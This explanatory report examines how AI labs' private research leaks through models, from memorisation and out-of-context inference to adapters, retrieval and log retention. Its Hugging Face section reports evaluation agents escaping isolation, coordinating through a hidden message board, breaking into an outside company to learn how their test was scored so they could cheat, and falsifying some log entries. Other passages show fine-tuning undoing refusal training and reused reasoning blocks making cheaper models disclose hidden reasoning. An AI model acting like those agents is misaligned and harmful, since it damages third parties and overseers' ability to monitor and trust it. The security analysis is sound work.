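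Employees already have the access that outsiders lack. The test alone gave a large part of 29,000 developers access to GfG, and a model trained on restricted files could reveal their contents to everyone who uses it. An internal model also lets an insider ask about another team's work without approaching anyone on that team.

Private text might also reach the public indirectly. The Decoder notes that Google's internal models could help the company build better models for release. If the internal models wrote training examples for a public model, passages of private code could end up in that model unless Google checked the examples. Little would carry over if they only reviewed code. The reports don't describe private code reaching a public model this way.

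### Defences and what they cost

Removing duplicates before training addresses the repetition that Carlini and colleagues measured, and can also save computation. But it works only if the software recognises the copies, and the simplest tools look for identical strings. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages their models had reproduced. Exact matching found no copy of about 90% of the passages over 150 words. When they ignored differences in capitalisation and punctuation, only about 13% remained without a match. An exact-match tool would have kept all the copies that differed in these details.

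Deduplication is harder for code because successive versions of a file differ by a line or two. A laboratory could match files more loosely and keep only one version, but it would lose the corrections and failed attempts from which GfG learns to repair code. Deduplication is still worth doing for files without this value, such as automatically saved settings. It won't protect a passage that the model memorizes from a single copy.

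An output filter compares a trained model's answers with protected text and blocks any that match. Gemini has one for copyrighted works. When the filter detects a recitation, it returns an empty answer and a notice naming the book. Liu and colleagues say this lowered some of Gemini's scores. *Sapiens* triggered the filter, but Gemini still reproduced enough of the book to score 85%, with about 42% of it in runs of at least 50 words.

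Using such a filter for research secrets would require giving the software that serves the model either the secret text or a fingerprint of it to compare with answers. Supplying the text itself creates another copy to guard. Either kind of filter can miss a paraphrase or a renamed variable, and one strict enough to catch a three-token setting will also block innocent uses of the same number. Filtering is harder still for an internal coding assistant, because much of its job is to reproduce private function names and build rules. The filter would have to check which files the user may read as well as whether the text is private.

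Laboratories can also train a model to decline requests for stored text. Liu and colleagues could test how durable this training is on Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta published the model both before and after instruction training, which teaches it to follow requests and refuse some of them. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book, including one passage of 2,680 words. Instruction training reduced recall to between about 10% and 25%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami's writing then raised it to between 50% and 80%.

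Refusal training hides stored text from ordinary users but does not remove it. That may be enough if employees can only query the model through a monitored service. It offers little protection if they can also fine-tune the model, as researchers in a laboratory often need to, or if someone steals the weights. Strict refusals would also irritate the assistant's intended users, since an engineer who asks for a function from her own team's repository has a good reason to want it word for word.

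Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. The usual method limits each record's influence on the weights and then adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the laboratory chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually requires more noise.

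Suppose a model trained without a particular file would produce a certain string once in a million attempts. Under differential privacy with ε set to 2, training on the file can raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million. But the guarantee covers only one record. If the string appears in ten files and the laboratory counts each as a separate record, the limit becomes the original probability multiplied by e^20, or about 485 million. Since a probability can't exceed one, this limit is no longer useful for that string. The laboratory can treat all ten files as one record if it finds them, but it must then add enough noise to hide the influence of the whole group.

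Differential privacy also takes more computation, and the noise it adds tends to damage what the model learns from rare examples. An internal library that only one team uses is rare in much the same way as a secret, so the model may fail to learn either. A training recipe that appears throughout the codebase is common enough for the model to learn despite the noise. Kini and colleagues don't report using differential privacy, and their results don't show how much of GfG's advantage would remain with it.

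A laboratory can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping sensitive files out of training. Finkler and colleagues tested one way to do this, called retrieval, alongside fine-tuning. When a programmer asks for help, the software searches the repository and adds the relevant code to the prompt. The original stays in a file with its own access list, and the laboratory can check the user's permissions before each search. If someone deletes the file, the next search won't find it, although an old agent log might still hold a copy.

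Kini and colleagues say retrieval gives mixed results because it depends on finding the right passages, but they did not compare it with GfG. Their experiment shows that a model trained on private code outperforms ordinary Gemini. They did not measure how much Google would lose by training on its widely used libraries and leaving its sensitive files to retrieval, or by giving each compartment a separate model.

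Google Cloud states that its Gemini service for cloud customers doesn't use their prompts or the generated responses to train the underlying models. A laboratory could similarly protect its most sensitive research teams' files by excluding them from training. The model behind the teams' coding assistant would then contain less information about their work, so the assistant would have to look up the relevant file each time someone asked.

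## Models that infer facts their training documents never state

Leaving a sensitive file out of training keeps its wording out of the model, but the remaining files may contain enough clues for the model to infer its contents. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes out-of-context reasoning as a language model reaching a conclusion through reasoning that doesn't appear in its prompt or output. For example, a model might name the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born without first writing down the year.

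In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing a dangerous fact from the training data keeps a model from learning it when indirect evidence remains scattered across many documents. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on such evidence and then asked them for the missing fact.

### Hidden cities, coins and functions

In the best-known test, researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between them and known cities. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that none was close enough to reveal a hidden city's location, and the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, none of which contained the city's real name.

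The researchers then asked the model which city the code name stood for, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. It answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The model could also use the answer in a related question. When it was asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

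Four more tests hid other kinds of fact. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Test | What one training example contained | What the model had to state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and another city | The city's name | Correct 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, with a slight lean towards the truth |
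| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, weaker on complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | The value of each hidden number | 80% average probability on the right value |

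The coin test shows most clearly that the models combined evidence from many documents. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document contained only one flip. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on the more biased coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference was enough to tell which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on.

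A model that answers "Paris" to every question will sometimes be right by chance. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. The trained models beat this baseline.

The researchers also put the evidence in the prompt instead of training on it. Given up to 200 examples, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. It beat the baseline on both function tests, but still did worse than after training. The comparison favours training, because the trained models saw thousands of relevant examples, the researchers had chosen tasks to demonstrate the effect, and they didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt. Still, it suggests that the trained models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling examples and reasoning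 from them when asked. If so, a security officer could read every training document without finding a fact that the finished model can state.

The models also failed at some inferences. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could state single functions but beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the output of another.

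### What later work found

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tests that both took. Several follow-up studies in 2025 found that models could describe habits they had picked up in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites models that learned from examples to choose the risky option and then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained on insecure code and then described its code as insecure.

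These results suggest that models might reveal tacit knowledge. If a model can describe a habit that its training data shows only through examples, one trained on years of code reviews might be able to state a rule that the reviewers follow but have never written down, and that nobody would have thought to redact.

The evidence on longer chains of reasoning is less clear. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), larger models are better at drawing a conclusion from one statement in their training data, but models struggle to chain several together. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on relations such as a < b and b < c, then tested them on a < c without giving the relations in the prompt. Performance varied with task complexity. But Evans describes recent posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on this kind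 of silent multi-step reasoning as a notable update on past work, so the older failures may not show what current models can do.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Connecting the Dots*, doubted that "reasoning" was the right word, arguing that the model can already represent Paris or the function x − 176 and that training only attaches the new label to it. The distinction matters little to a laboratory whose secret has leaked, but it suggests that the easiest secrets to infer are those the model could already express, such as a number or a choice between known methods.

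### The ratio that a redactor missed

Suppose a laboratory wants to hide how much text it uses to train a model of a given size. A rival who knew the ratio of training tokens to parameters (the model's individual weights) could see how the laboratory divides its computing power between a larger model and more data. Before the laboratory trains an internal assistant on company files, a redactor deletes every statement that the ratio is 40.

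A hardware plan still gives the model's size as 200 billion parameters, because staff need to know how much memory the model needs. A report from the data team gives the training set as 8 trillion tokens. An assistant that has learned both figures can divide them and state the ratio, 40 tokens per parameter. It can write out the division before answering, so it doesn't need to combine the figures silently. A user can also ask for the two numbers separately and divide them.

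The redactor might notice this and delete the model's size as well. But a common approximation puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If a budget document gives training compute C as 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the number of training tokens D is known to be 8 × 10¹², then the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a parameter count N of 9.6 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 8 × 10¹²), or 200 billion. Anyone with two of these three numbers can calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters, so the redactor has to remove at least two. A set of files with 1,000 such numbers has 499,500 pairs, and few redactors will check them all.

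Larger collections of evidence are even harder to clean. A redactor could delete a filter's threshold from the code but leave 10,000 log entries, each with a web page's score and whether the filter kept the page. No entry contains the threshold, but a model could estimate it closely from all the entries together, much as it could infer the function from inputs and outputs in the function test.

So searching the training data for the deleted words is a weak check. A better one is to ask the trained model for the fact, in many ways. Researchers already run a similar test on documents: *Nothing to See Here* (2026) describes RedacBench, which measures whether forbidden information can still be inferred from a redacted document and how much harmless information survives. Redaction can also have unexpected effects. *CIPHER* (2026) tested how well models reason over sensitive records in three fields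 and found that privacy measures sometimes removed cues the model needed and sometimes removed misleading ones. A redactor who deletes a misleading cue could make the secret easier to infer. (The comparison of redacted and restored records used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B.)

A model can infer a secret only if the remaining documents depend on it in some way, and many secrets leave no such trace. If neither the token count nor the computing budget appears anywhere, the model's size alone won't reveal the ratio. Treutlein and colleagues also used thousands of short, uniform examples that all referred to the same code name, while a laboratory's files cover many models and versions. An assistant might therefore divide one model's tokens by another's parameters and give a confident wrong answer. A research secret is also often valuable because it differs from what everyone else does, and the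 Ankara result suggests that a model may fall back on the familiar published value.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety depended on them. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they tested, are now several generations old, so a laboratory shouldn't rely much on that conclusion.

### One adapter for each compartment

If the danger comes from combining documents, a laboratory can train separate models on them. It could train one assistant on the hardware plan and another on the data report, and give each team access only to its own assistant. But it would then have to train, store and run a full model for every compartment.

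An adapter applies the same idea with less computation. The laboratory leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that it can switch on or off. The most common type, LoRA, trains two narrow matrices, B and A, for each large matrix W in the model, which uses W + BA in place of W when the adapter is on. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of B and A is 64, B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

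*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives each "security domain" its own adapter. A security domain is a set of records that require the same credentials, similar to RAND's compartment. When a user sends a question, a login system looks up which domains that person may see and attaches a list of them that the user can't change. The software then switches on only the matching adapters. The paper proves that the other adapters are never used to compute the answer, whatever the question, provided that the login system works and nobody tampers with the list.

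This is much stronger protection than telling a model what not to reveal. When the researchers trained a single adapter on all the data and marked each question with a phrase such as "use domain 1", the phrase had little effect on the model's answers.

Many users need access to more than one domain, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to serve them. Activate switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects, but the adapters interfere with one another, and performance collapses beyond two domains. Merge combines the adapters into one beforehand, and its performance degrades more slowly as domains are added. Union trains a new adapter on the combined data for each set of domains that some user may see. It works best, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, each of which could need its own adapter. The researchers expect a real organisation would need far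 fewer.

### How well the separation works

To audit the system, an auditor asks a question about a domain while logged in as a user with access to it, then asks the same question as a user without access. The difference in answer quality is |U(i) − U(j)|, where U measures quality from 0 to 1 and i and j are the two users' domains. The utility gap index is the average of this difference over all pairs.

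The domain distinguishability index relies on membership inference, which scores how likely a passage is to have been in a model's training data. The easiest version to interpret is the probability that a passage from the active domain scores higher than one from a different domain. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With one domain active, this index was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five datasets, depending on the scoring method. It stayed close to 0.5 for the system that relied on a phrase in the prompt. The utility gap was smaller, at about 0.5 on factual questions in ten subjects and almost zero on medical articles. The researchers had divided those articles into ten artificial domains, so an adapter for one domain could answer questions about another almost as well as that domain's own adapter. A laboratory would probably have the same difficulty, because its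 compartments often cover different parts of the same project. A small gap could mean that the separation had failed or just that the subjects overlapped.

A high distinguishability score shows only that the right adapter is on. If the hardware plan and the data report are in the same compartment, that compartment's adapter can still reveal the ratio to anyone allowed to use it.

Training separate adapters made little difference to accuracy on some datasets and lowered it greatly on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, one adapter trained on all ten subjects answered 17% of new factual questions exactly right, while separate adapters answered 2%. On a much larger collection of news articles, the single adapter scored 17% and the separate adapters 18%. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the poor result to how little data each separate adapter had. Small research teams with few documents would also have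 little data for each adapter.

The experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters and one training run per setting. They also depend on the assumption that the main model contains no secrets. Google's GfG doesn't satisfy that assumption, because its main weights contain private material.

Later designs try to make adapters more practical. *AC-LoRA* picks the user's permitted adapters whose training documents most resemble the question. *PermDoRA* (2026) combines permitted adapters when the question arrives and studies how they interfere with each other, but offers no formal privacy guarantee. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on the raw data and others on a masked or blurred version, so that a user without the right key can still get a useful answer.

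*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against strict separation because restricted knowledge and general ability are so entangled in a model's weights that dividing them cleanly damages the model. It proposes adjusting the model's internal signals to match each user's access rights. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) goes further and trains one model to reason about who may know what before it answers. These designs avoid splitting the data, but the restricted knowledge stays in weights that serve everyone. Their protection depends on the model's behaviour, which is much harder to prove correct than a switch. A switch seems safer for a research secret that would be hard to recover once leaked.

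### Training or retrieval

A laboratory can instead leave the files out of training and rely on retrieval, in which case the search software has to enforce access control. Jayaraman and colleagues define correct access control for retrieval much as they do for adapters, with permitted passages in place of permitted weights, but they didn't test it.

Retrieval handles combinations of compartments far more easily than adapters do. If a researcher is allowed to read both the hardware plan and the data report, the search can return both, and the model can divide a figure from one by a figure from the other. The laboratory doesn't have to train an adapter for that pair of compartments, and the access log shows that someone opened both files. Withdrawing a file is also simpler than with adapters, although *SEQR* (2025) points out that an organisation can quickly retrain a single adapter when it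 has to remove data.

With retrieval, a model may lose the ability to notice patterns across thousands of records. A search might return twenty of the 10,000 filter logs, which would give only a rough idea of the threshold. Even when the evidence is in the prompt, current models miss some of what it implies. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that the best reasoning models didn't fully solve a task that required inferring a hidden layout from examples and then using it. In one case in *CL-bench Life* (2026), GPT-5.4 listed the surface disagreements in a community's discussions but missed the deeper ones.

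Because of this weakness, researchers miss some insights, but accidental disclosure is also a little less likely. The weakness matters less for a research agent that can run code, because the agent can load all 10,000 entries and calculate the threshold. The laboratory would then have to control which files the agent may open and where it may send the result.

Retrieval looks like the better default for most sensitive research. Adapters make more sense when one team uses a large, stable body of material every day and the model has to learn a style as well as look up facts, as with the documentation for an internal programming tool. With either method, a laboratory that wants to keep the ratio secret has to decide who may see both the hardware plan and the data report, because anyone who can read both can calculate the ratio without a model.

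## What agents wrote down in the Hugging Face incident

A redactor can only remove knowledge that somebody has written down. Researchers leave much of what they know unwritten, but AI agents write down much more as they work. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and outsiders later got an unusually full view of the agents' notes.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software, and had meant to keep the agents apart. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. They then reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt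 (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

Because this was a cyber evaluation, the notes are about hacking rather than AI training recipes. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the notes are fairly good evidence of how much a laboratory's own agents write when they work on a hard problem for days.

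### The size and contents of the record

Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, an average of about 58 per agent. Some agents sent far more than others, and one sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long.

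Wijk and colleagues used text patterns to sort the entries on the main message board:

| Kind of entry | Number, 7–13 July | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | Findings, suggestions and warnings |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | Appeals for help, notes or a particular file |
| Results | 6,716 | Outcomes of tests |
| Files | 5,161 | Mostly compressed archives, with some scripts and data |
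| Coordination | 3,810 | Claims to own a task, requests to wait, vetoes |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | Reports that background programs posted |

Agents offered information or ideas about twice as often as they asked for something. (The sorting left about 75,000 entries without a category. Wijk and colleagues suspect that most of these are fragments of files.)

Hugging Face built a separate record of what the agents did. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. Many of the actions were probably exploratory. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agents were mapping out what they could do.

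Hugging Face needed the agents' logs as well as its own to produce this timeline. The agents had worked partly from an outside computer and left logs there. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own platform. This gave a company other than OpenAI part of the working record of OpenAI's internal agents, and Hugging Face could read most of what it obtained.

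### How other agents used the notes

The agent that started the main message board eventually concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget asked for the first agent's full notes. The first agent compressed them into a file and posted it. The new agent saw that the first had already inspected a piece of source code, so it skipped that step, and it went on to direct the work of hundreds of other agents. A person who takes over a colleague's project can also get notes, but usually has to ask about anything the colleague didn't think to include.

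Some of the most useful notes were about failures. On 9 July, one agent volunteered for a test that might restart its computing environment or end its run for good. It promised to report back but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents posted warnings that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test.

Other notes read more like ordinary debugging. The agents' environments sometimes restarted without explanation, and in an early message an agent blamed a shortage of memory. The theory lost support when agents reported restarts that had happened while they were using little memory. Later, one agent wrote a program that posted a regular signal to the board, so that a break in the signal would show when a restart had happened. Anyone reading these messages learns a theory, the evidence against it and a better way to measure the problem. Agents also seem to have copied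 their notes to the board so that the notes would survive a restart.

Mistakes also spread through the board. Within hours, the agents had found answers that OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted. But they had read a published paper about the test and inferred that a second check would disqualify answers obtained the wrong way. The first agent presented this check as a fact in its messages to its successor. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get round the check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

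An agent that helped coordinate the break-in hoped to find logs from earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." A company trying to catch up with a rival would have the same reason to want the rival's logs.

### From a researcher's memory to a file

An experiment in which agents did AI research shows how similar records build up in a laboratory. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model can handle reliably. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and paid time on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the experiments.

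The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. Its log still shows what it tried and why it moved on. A human researcher usually starts with several hunches, tries some briefly, drops most of them, and publishes the one that worked. Her colleagues may hear about the others, but a stranger reading the paper won't.

Getting the machines to work takes a different kind of know-how. Four of the GPU machines that the same agent had rented kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. An experienced engineer might do this in ten minutes and write nothing down, then remember the fix when a colleague has the same problem. An agent's log records the error messages, the commands it tried and the fix, in order.

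The agents then ran hundreds of experiments, each with its own settings. In the personas project, a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs failed, and the agent recorded the result. People record failed runs too, especially when their software does it automatically, but they often leave out what they expected and why they stopped. An agent may write its reason for stopping in a code comment or a progress note before starting the next run. These agents also wrote a single script to reproduce all the results in their papers, which would make the results easy for a thief to reproduce too.

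Finally, the agents wrote reports and sent them to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of criticism. Their projects contain written objections to each draft and a record of what changed in response, whereas much of the criticism a human researcher receives is spoken, in a supervisor's office or after a talk.

Agents and human researchers differ in degree in what they write down. Good researchers keep notebooks, and Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a place to keep a research log. Nobody has measured how much of a laboratory's tacit knowledge has moved into agent logs. An agent can't record a hunch that a researcher never tells it, although it may work out the same thing itself and write that down.

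One of the two original papers was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the detailed logs of that project and the paper the agent had written. Even a failed attempt can reveal which question a research team thinks is worth asking. One of their agents also saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Someone who stole that repository for the research might also gain access to another system.

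### Reading the records, for theft and for defence

A spy who befriends a researcher has to know what to ask, and learns only what she remembers and is willing to discuss. If he copies a folder of agent logs instead, he can search it for "failed" or the name of a setting, and search it again a year later when he has a new question. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. As agents write down more of what people used to keep only in memory, a computer break-in can yield more of what a spy once had to get from people.

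The volume of the logs gives some protection. Wijk and colleagues could not read all their material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that took part in the attack. Those agents produced over a thousand pages, made errors that took some time to catch, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Individual messages were also often hard to understand without a lot of context.

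The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model use, which is within the $1 million budget RAND assumes for one operation by a criminal group or a team of industrial spies. A thief looking for one training recipe would probably spend much less than the investigators, who were trying to explain the behaviour of 1,200 agents.

Hugging Face's experience suggests that some logs are also much quicker to read than they look. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that AI analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside supplier. A thief could run an open-weight model on his own machines too, so no supplier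 would notice what he was reading.

The same searches can help a laboratory detect a theft and work out what the thief took, but somebody has to act on the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents' heavy use of the package service caused an outage on 4 July, which led to another investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, incident-response leaders still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

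Agents had falsified log entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting its past record. Many transcripts had short gaps, though, often because a restart had wiped recent activity. A laboratory that relies on logs to detect theft should therefore store a copy where the agents it monitors can't change it.

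### Two rejected papers and what the records leave out

Kirgis and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that someone who stole the agents' extensive records would have everything needed to continue the research. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their machines and ran their experiments without human help, except when the researchers fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

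The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet they thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and much like their own. The agents went wrong later, when they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones too quickly, and wrote long papers about what had not worked. Both agents had spent less than half of their model credit when they stopped.

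A human reviewer objected that one agent had picked the personality traits in its study by hand. The agent's final self-review made nearly the same objection, but listed it among many smaller ones. In general, the agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats, where an experienced researcher might have started again. They had already recorded the relevant knowledge but failed to see which objection mattered most, and a longer log would not obviously have helped them with that.

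Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but again produced no new contribution, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the original software caused the failure. But the evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself out of control. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became attached to an early conclusion. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

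The agents in the experiment received a question but not the original authors' notes, code or failed attempts, so the experiment did not test how much stolen records would help. A thief with a laboratory's logs would start with much more, perhaps including the answer. To measure the difference, researchers could give one group of agents the authors' full working notes and another group only the question, then compare the papers. If the group with the notes still failed, that would be much better evidence that an important part of the skill remains in people's heads.

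Experienced researchers at a rival laboratory could read a stolen log and see which objection was fatal, even if an agent could not. The lack of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in agents therefore offers more protection against a criminal who can't do the research than against a competitor who can. It may also matter less for work with a clear numerical target, such as making a training run faster, where agents have done much better. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of leading laboratories' progress depends on open-ended research.

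Poor judgement also makes the records less valuable. A list of failed approaches saves a rival time only if the approaches really don't work. The agents often rejected ideas after weak tests, so a rival who trusted their logs might abandon something promising. Later agents inside the laboratory could make the same mistake if they treat the notes as settled.

### How long to keep the logs

Deleting logs soon after each experiment would leave less to steal, but it would also destroy evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. If the service had automatically deleted entries after seven days, everything from before 13 July would have been lost, including the record of most of the attack. Engineers could also lose logs they need. If a training run became unstable, the only record of the last time this happened might be a two-month-old log that had already been deleted.

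OpenAI had found a better compromise earlier that month. On 5 July, it took the compromised package service offline and preserved its storage. It then gave the agents a fresh version with none of the old messages. The agents could no longer read the notes, but investigators still could. (Agents built a new board two days after work resumed on the fresh version, using a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed.)

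Lawsuits are another reason to keep records, but they can also expose them. In US cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The law firm Steptoe points out that the federal discovery rule covers data "stored in any medium", so a company must produce agent notes on the same terms as its other records. Lawyers normally have to infer what a company knew from emails, drafts and calendars, but an agent may have written down what it found and why it went ahead.

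Suppose a rival accuses a laboratory of stealing its method for filtering training data. The case may depend on whether the laboratory knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the method improperly. Dated logs of forty trials could help show that the laboratory developed the filter independently, while an agent's note that it took the threshold from a leaked file could undermine that claim. Steptoe describes similar questions in patent law. A company may owe higher damages if it knew it was infringing a patent, and it can lose the ability to enforce its own patent if it deliberately hid important earlier work from the Patent Office. An agent's literature search might contain that earlier work.

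Steptoe expects someone to use agent records this way eventually, but cites no case in which a court has accepted them as proof of what a company knew. A company could argue that no employee ever read the note. This may be plausible when agents produce thousands of pages a day, but it would also be an awkward admission of how little the company supervises them.

A laboratory may have to show its research logs to a competitor's lawyers even if it wins its case. Courts can limit the damage, for example with a prosecution bar, which stops lawyers who have seen a rival's confidential information from drafting patents, partly because people find it hard to ignore what they have learned. But a laboratory can't destroy the logs when a dispute appears, because US law generally requires a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and courts can penalise companies that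 don't.

Careless storage can weaken a laboratory's legal position too. US trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. If every employee and agent can read the logs of the most sensitive project, the laboratory may find it harder to argue that it took such measures.

A laboratory could delete agents' temporary copies quickly and keep one complete log in a separate store that few people can open. It would suspend deletion whenever it expected a lawsuit or began a security investigation. An engineer who wanted to know how an agent had fixed an earlier crash would have to ask someone with access, and might find it quicker to work out the fix again.

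## Recovering hidden reasoning from published agent logs

A laboratory can store its agent logs securely and still not know everything in them, because the provider of a commercial model usually encrypts part of the log and the customer has no key. In the summer of 2026, researchers found that outsiders could read the encrypted parts anyway, including in logs that developers had already posted online.

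### Why providers encrypt reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through APIs, which let customers' software send requests to a model. Customers see at most a summary of a model's reasoning trace. The main commercial reason for hiding the full trace is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model on a stronger model's output. A trace would show the student how the stronger model reached its answer, which the answer alone does not show. Traces may also contain private data, or harmful details that the model left out of its answer.

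An agent may send many requests in one session, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue from where it stopped. To avoid storing this reasoning themselves, providers encrypt it and send it to the customer as a block of text, which the customer's software returns with the next request. An authentication code in the block lets the provider detect any alteration. The block also tends to end up in the agent log with the rest of the session.

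Developers often publish these logs so that others can check or continue their work, and some first remove names and passwords from the visible text. Encrypted blocks look like long runs of random characters, so developers who couldn't read them had little reason to suspect that strangers could.

### What the August paper recovered

The providers had protected the blocks against alteration but had not tied them to the customer or conversation they came from. They also appeared to use a single key for everyone. In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green found that he could reuse blocks across sessions. He wrote in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) that his weekend project mostly didn't expose "a particularly exciting vulnerability". He said the providers acknowledged no security implications.

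Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, showed that the implications were serious. Blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also worked for other customers and, to varying degrees, for other models from the same provider. The researchers could therefore get a cheaper model with weaker safeguards to write out reasoning that the provider had trained its best models not to reveal. (One exception was Claude Fable 5, whose reasoning no other Claude model would accept.)

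The researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. About three quarters of the blocks came from OpenAI's models and the rest from Anthropic's, so the evidence about Google's models comes from the researchers' own test sessions.

The paper's headline figures of 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information include material from benchmarks, some of which give agents an invented person's details to work with. The table excludes the benchmark sessions.

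| Item | Distinct items in genuine sessions | Found only in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens | 24 | 3 |
| Private keys | 7 | 0 |
| Personal information | 204 | 13 |
| File and repository paths | 279 | 24 |
| Other, mostly technical identifiers | 95 | 11 |

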